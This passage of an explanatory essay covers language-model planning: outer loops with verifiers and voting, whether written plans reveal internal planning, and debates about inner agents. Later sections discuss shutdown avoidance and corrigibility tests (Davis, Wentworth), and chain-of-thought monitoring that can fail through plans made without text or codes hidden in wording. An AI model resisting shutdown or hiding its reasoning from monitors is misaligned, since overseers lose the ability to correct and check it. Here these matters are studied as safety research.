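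Adding a planner can make results worse if the problem description is wrong. On Sokoban corridors of 90 to 100 squares, the system raised GPT-5-mini's score from about 13% to 34% and GPT-5's from 34% to 40%, but it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. The scores probably fell because the description gave the wrong corridor length, an error Monti and colleagues reported in SokoBench. A verifier that works from the same description can't catch this mistake.

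Re-prompting still helped mid-sized models on harder domains. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 26.0% to 68.7% in Floortile and from 0% to 34.0% in Childsnack. The strongest models now solve most small benchmark tasks without it, so it can add little there. It could help more on larger tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of 360 in Corrêa's study, but the study did not test how many of those failures a second attempt or an error message would have fixed. Even when a model is right 97% of the time, a verifier is also useful because it shows the user which plans are wrong.

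### A million calls for a million moves

The most extreme use of an outer loop so far solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gave each move its own set of calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. In the Apple study, single responses began to fail at seven or eight disks.

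Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, and the program inserted both into the next prompt. No prompt contained a long history in which earlier mistakes could mislead the model.

A single wrong move would have ruined the solution, so the program took votes. It kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because those responses were more often wrong. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, then

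P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting every move right is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. Small changes in k make an enormous difference:

| Required lead (k) | All moves right, if 0.1% of votes are wrong | All moves right, if 1% of votes are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
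| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues accepted a move once it led by three votes, and the program completed the puzzle without a mistake. The number of votes needed for each move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the method remains practical for very long tasks.

The researchers divided the task into steps themselves, with one move per step, and put the strategy into every prompt. Models had suggested this strategy most often, but the model did not have to devise it or choose between plans in any call. The experiment shows that voting and external state can make a small model carry out a known procedure almost perfectly, but it offers little evidence about finding a procedure. The paper mentions promising early tests in which models also divided up the task, but those involved multiplying large numbers.

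Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a model gets a particular move right only 40% of the time and the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of success at that move to 23%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces on each side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 pieces. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting and had the optimal strategy in the prompt.

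Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by asking for longer sequences when the votes on a move disagreed. The model wrote out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the program counted votes from these sequences. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side, or 195 moves, while one isolated call per move failed beyond 11 pieces. GPT-5.2 also did better on the larger puzzles when it could choose how many moves to make per call. Dividing a task as finely as possible removes context that leads to errors, but also context that a model could use to notice them.

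### Repairing a plan and observing the world

In most of these experiments, the model could have worked out everything in the feedback from the prompt. When a verifier reports that A is not free at step three, it has only applied the rules to the starting position. A model that needs this message has therefore failed to plan that part correctly.

Other feedback gives a model facts that no planner could have known. The driver taking medicine to the clinic can plan for both an open and a closed bridge, but can't know in advance which branch will apply. If a lorry breaks down on the ferry ramp, the driver may face a situation that no branch covers. A new prompt at that point responds to a change in the world, so it would be unfair to count it against the original plan.

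Many tests of agents mix feedback that provides new facts with feedback that corrects planning errors. In a simulated home, "the milk is not in the fridge" may be new information to any planner, while "you can't take the milk because the fridge is closed" corrects an error the model could have avoided. If both messages arrive through the same loop, the number of calls or the final success rate doesn't show how much help the agent needed with planning. A test could separate the two by giving the model all the relevant facts at the start and keeping the world unchanged. Any remaining benefit from the loop would come from repairing the plan, additional computation or external state.

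The difference also affects when to check a plan. An agent that tries to take milk from a closed fridge wastes one action and learns that the fridge is closed. In Sokoban, a bad push may leave a box stuck in a corner, and no later prompt can free it. A verifier could find the bad push before the agent moves, provided the plan includes the steps that reveal the error. An agent that chooses one action after each observation has no such plan to check.

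## What a written plan shows about planning inside the model

A plan that passes a verifier is useful whatever process produced it. Readers often take a good plan as a sign that the model planned internally. Their usually unstated reasoning is roughly that writing a good plan requires planning, and the model wrote one without help, so the planning happened inside the model.

The premise that good plans require planning is doubtful. In the online dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, forum users habryka and dxu give the example of tic-tac-toe, which a player can play perfectly by following fixed rules, without looking ahead. They expect goal-directed search to beat such rules once the setting is complex enough, but they don't know how complex that is. The conclusion that the planning happened inside the model is also ambiguous, because "inside the model" could mean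 in the network's activations or in the text the model wrote along the way.

A good plan can still be evidence of internal planning. How much it should change a reader's mind depends on how often a model without internal planning would have done as well:

new odds = old odds × P(good plan | internal planning) / P(good plan | no internal planning)

How strongly a written plan suggests internal planning depends more on the task than on the plan's quality. In an invented example, a model with internal planning writes a good holiday itinerary 95% of the time, and a model that relies on standard recipes does so 80% of the time. A reader who thought the two equally likely should raise their confidence that the model plans internally only from 50% to 54% after seeing one good itinerary. Now suppose the task is an unfamiliar puzzle that the model must answer without reasoning text, and the success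 rates are 60% and 5%. One success should raise the same reader's confidence from 50% to 92%.

### Three hypotheses about the same plan

A valid plan for the three blocks could have come about in at least three ways:

- **Recall.** The model has seen this plan, or one very like it, and reproduces it with the right names filled in.
- **Working it out in writing.** The model settles each part as it gets there, using the text it has already written.
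- **Settling it in advance.** The network fixes the plan in its activations before the response begins, and the response copies it out.

A reasoning model's final answer often copies a plan from its chain of thought. That plan was already written as text before the answer began, so this is a case where the model worked it out in writing.

Four kinds of experiment can help tell these hypotheses apart.

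| Experiment | Recall | Worked out in writing | Settled in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid reasoning text | Little change on familiar tasks | Large loss if early steps depend on later ones | Little change |
| Replace the names | Large loss, unless the model recognises the task | Smaller loss, more reasoning text | Smaller loss, if the network can still read the task |
| Alter an early step in the text | The model continues the memorised sequence | The model adapts the remaining steps | The model continues its original plan or has to make a new one |
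| Suppress the representation of a later step | Depends on whether the network retrieves the plan whole or piece by piece | Little effect on earlier steps | Earlier steps change |

A model told not to write out its reasoning still generates the plan token by token, so it can start with a safe action and work out the rest as it writes. A stricter test would ask only for the decisive step, such as which block to pick up once C is on the table. A three-block puzzle has few possible answers, so a researcher would need many larger puzzles to rule out lucky guesses.

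Replacing the names mainly tests recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on Corrêa's tasks with random names, so it can't have been reciting whole plans tied to familiar words. Its longer reasoning text is also consistent with working the plans out in writing. But it could have recalled a general method, and replacing the names does little to rule that out.

A researcher can alter an early step by editing the model's unfinished response and letting it continue. In the three-block plan, the researcher could change "pick up B" to "pick up A". A model reciting the standard solution would continue with "stack B on C", which is illegal because the hand now holds A, whereas a model working from the edited plan would put A down and then pick up B.

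A model that adapts can replan from the new text, but this doesn't reveal how it arrived at the original plan. If it fails to adapt, it may be following a stored plan, or it may be imitating a careless writer, since Sinha and colleagues found that conventional models make more mistakes after a history that contains mistakes.

Random sampling also limits how firmly a network can fix a plan in advance. Suppose the network gives "B" a 60% probability of being the next block and "A" 40%. The software draws one of them after the forward pass has finished, so the forward pass itself doesn't determine which block comes next. The network could still have prepared for both, as the features for "rabbit" and "habit" in the rhyming experiments suggest.

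Suppressing the representation of a later step, such as "A goes on last", is the most direct test of whether the model settled its plan in advance. A memorised plan could also pass this test if the model retrieves it all at once, so the experiment would be more informative on a new task with unfamiliar names.

### Plans without an inner agent

What a plan reveals about a model also matters to an argument about AI safety. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Davis, 2023) is a fictional debate between Simplicia, who finds language models encouraging, and Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to be disastrous. One of Simplicia's examples is SayCan, a system in which a language model turns "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot: find a sponge, pick it up and bring it to the user. She thinks the model learned to do this from data, not by search.

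Doomimir distrusts conclusions drawn from behaviour alone. He compares the model to a captured alien who has learned to act in a play. The director can't tell whether the actress will rebel after the show from her character's obedience in the script.

Doomimir and Simplicia also discuss an informal version of replacing the names. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4 appears to follow the reasoning that an AI with a goal should avoid being shut down. Doomimir objects that the standard example, an AI that maximises paperclips, was surely in the training data. Simplicia says that replacing "paperclips" with a nonsense word gives much the same result. Doomimir replies that he meant the "maximizing AI" part, which the replacement left unchanged. The same problem arises when Gemini recognises Sokoban behind random strings, because a model can recognise a story or a puzzle from its structure.

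One commenter rejects the comparison with the actress because it assumes what it is meant to show, that the network contains an agent with its own goals. The commenter sees no evidence of such an agent in GPT-4, nor any trend towards one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They argue that a more capable model is better at calculating which text comes next, and that its training objective doesn't require it to have goals. The commenter still expects GPT-4 to be able to write plans when asked, so on this view a written plan is no evidence that the model has goals.

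Another commenter replies that a network can't calculate the exact probabilities of all text, so it has to rely on shortcuts, and an inner agent could be a useful one. This is a fair objection to the claim that prediction rules out an inner agent, but the comment gives no experimental evidence that training finds this shortcut.

Both sides' views are compatible with internal plans, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's plans for rhymes. A network can plan a rhyme without having a goal that lasts beyond the poem. Evidence of an internal plan therefore counts against the idea that networks only ever plan one word ahead, but it barely affects the question of whether they contain an inner agent.

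### Planning by the model and planning by the system

One commenter in the same discussion takes a different view and attributes the agency to the system around the model. The commenter imagines a prompt that gives the SHA-256 hash of a random password and asks for a plausible guess. A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A person could still get the password in other ways, for example by paying the prompt's author $5.

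The commenter then argues that a language model that has to continue the text directly will fail on this prompt, while a person free to act before replying will probably succeed. A program like AutoGPT would probably fail with the models of 2023 but might succeed with a stronger model or a better program. The commenter attributes the difference to agency, which the person has and the model alone lacks.

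The critic of the actress comparison answers that the test leaves the model no room for intermediate actions, because it has to guess in its next tokens. GPT-4 could probably suggest paying for the password if someone asked it for ideas. The two commenters disagree less about what the model can do than about whether the lack of intermediate actions is a limit of language models or a feature of the test.

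Reasoning models change part of this example because they can consider how to find the password before they answer. They still can't pay anyone without an outer loop, in which a program turns their text into a payment.

*Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (Wentworth, 2023) developed from a comment on Davis's debate. Davis had shown GPT-4 agreeing to be shut down so that a user could adjust its goals, as an example of corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. Wentworth objects that nobody in the example tried to shut anything down, because the user only typed a sentence about a shutdown and the model produced a sentence in reply.

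He proposes a better experiment with an AutoGPT-style system, where the plans lead to real actions:

1. Add a sentence to every prompt telling the model that it is an obedient, corrigible AI.
2. Give the system a goal, let it run for a while and pause it.
3. Where the program normally stores observations, write that the user is trying to shut it down.
4. Let it run again, and check whether it forms a plan that permits the shutdown and then carries that plan out.

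Wentworth expects such a system to pass, and he would count this as evidence of some corrigibility in that system. It would not necessarily be evidence about the same language model in another set-up. Similarly, if an AutoGPT-style program books a complicated trip, this shows that the model, prompts, memory and tools can plan the trip together. The model may be unable to do so alone, and it might plan better in a better program.

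Some readers thought Wentworth's claim was too strong. One pointed out that a model which says it would allow a shutdown is more likely to allow one than a model which says it wouldn't, so its answer is at least weak evidence. Another suggested giving the model a function described as permanently deleting the model, telling it to shut itself down, and checking whether it calls the function. That test is closer to the actual behaviour. The equivalent for planning is to execute the plan in a simulator instead of asking the model whether the plan would work.

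### Long plans from short steps

In the dialogue between habryka and dxu, one speaker compares a forward pass to half a second of brain activity, since both do a limited amount of work. The speaker argues that long-term reasoning therefore can't require considering the whole problem at once. People concentrate on a difficult part, solve it, and use the result in the larger problem. On this account, general reasoning comes from recurrence, where each step builds on the last. A language model could get this recurrence from the token loop, in which each token it generates becomes input for the next.

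The speakers disagree about whether training teaches models to use the loop well. One calls the models of the time "1-token reasoners", because they learned to get the next token right. An "n-token reasoner" would also choose early tokens for their effect on later ones. Teacher forcing doesn't reward this, because the network's own choices never affect what it has to predict later.

The speaker illustrates this with a problem so long that the model can no longer read its opening statement. Repeating the statement every few thousand tokens would solve this, but a model trained to imitate people will do it only if people do. The speaker guesses that reinforcement learning could teach the habit with as few as several hundred examples.

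The other speaker answers with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself. Its network learned from searches of 800 positions, but it also improves play when it guides much larger searches. Reasoning that works at one length may therefore combine into longer reasoning without special training. The first speaker would accept this argument for a model that had learned to reason over 2,048 tokens, but thinks language models had learned to reason over only one token.

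The dialogue predates reasoning models, but one speaker describes training much like theirs, in which the model writes a chain of thought and is rewarded only for the end result. The speaker expected this to allow a great deal of step-by-step optimisation. Later results support that expectation. GPT-5, for example, can keep a running total over more than 2,000 steps in one response. These results also suggest that ordinary training left this ability underused, though they don't show how much of it the models already had.

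*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a training objective doesn't determine what the resulting process is like. In its example, a child learns addition partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a sum doesn't experience it as guessing words. The analogy removes some people's objection that a next-token predictor can't really plan because prediction is all it does, but it isn't evidence that models plan internally.

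A narrower claim is that models do at most trivial goal-directed reasoning within a single forward pass. It came up in an exchange following *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a post that describes the feared inner planner as a "homunculus", a tiny human-like thing plotting inside the model. One participant imagined AI agents that could transform research but could reason about goals only in natural language. Another thought the idea of a system automating all research without goal-directed reasoning was incoherent. The first agreed and explained that the limit applied to each forward pass, not to the whole agent.

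Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as non-trivial. Astra scored perfectly on chained lookups without a chain of thought, which took more than a trivial amount of sequential work, but it did less well on puzzles such as the Tower of London. One speaker in the dialogue also accepts that a large enough network could fit some search into one pass if training favors doing so.

### Reading the plan

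If long plans have to pass through text, people can read them before anyone acts on them. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have a related safety advantage. These agents pursue a goal through an outer loop, and the system stores the goal in natural language that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this architecture makes the agent's behaviour predictable. An overseer could also compare the stored goal with each new plan and stop the program if they diverge.

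This kind of oversight works only for plans that need text. A model that has to order hundreds of blocks will very probably write intermediate results in its response, but a harmful act that depends on one decision, such as deleting a file when a certain name appears in it, may leave none. As models solve longer tasks without a chain of thought, fewer plans need text. Designs that feed internal vectors back into the network in place of tokens would reduce the number further.

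A written plan is evidence of planning inside the model only if the text also reflects the computation that produces the plan. Studies of reasoning traces have found that models can benefit from text whose ordinary meaning has little to do with the problem. Wentworth writes that the most worrying problems are usually ones that aren't obvious from visible behaviour, including text. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that the model's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

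Researchers can partly test whether a model's plan depends on the written text by editing its chain of thought and letting the model continue. If they reword the text without changing its meaning and the plan stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on a code hidden in the wording. They could then change the meaning of one step, for example by writing that B is on the table when it is really under A. If the later steps don't change to match, the model is probably getting its information from somewhere else, possibly just the original prompt. These tests can't reveal a plan that the network completes without writing anything, so an overseer would have to examine the activations to find one.
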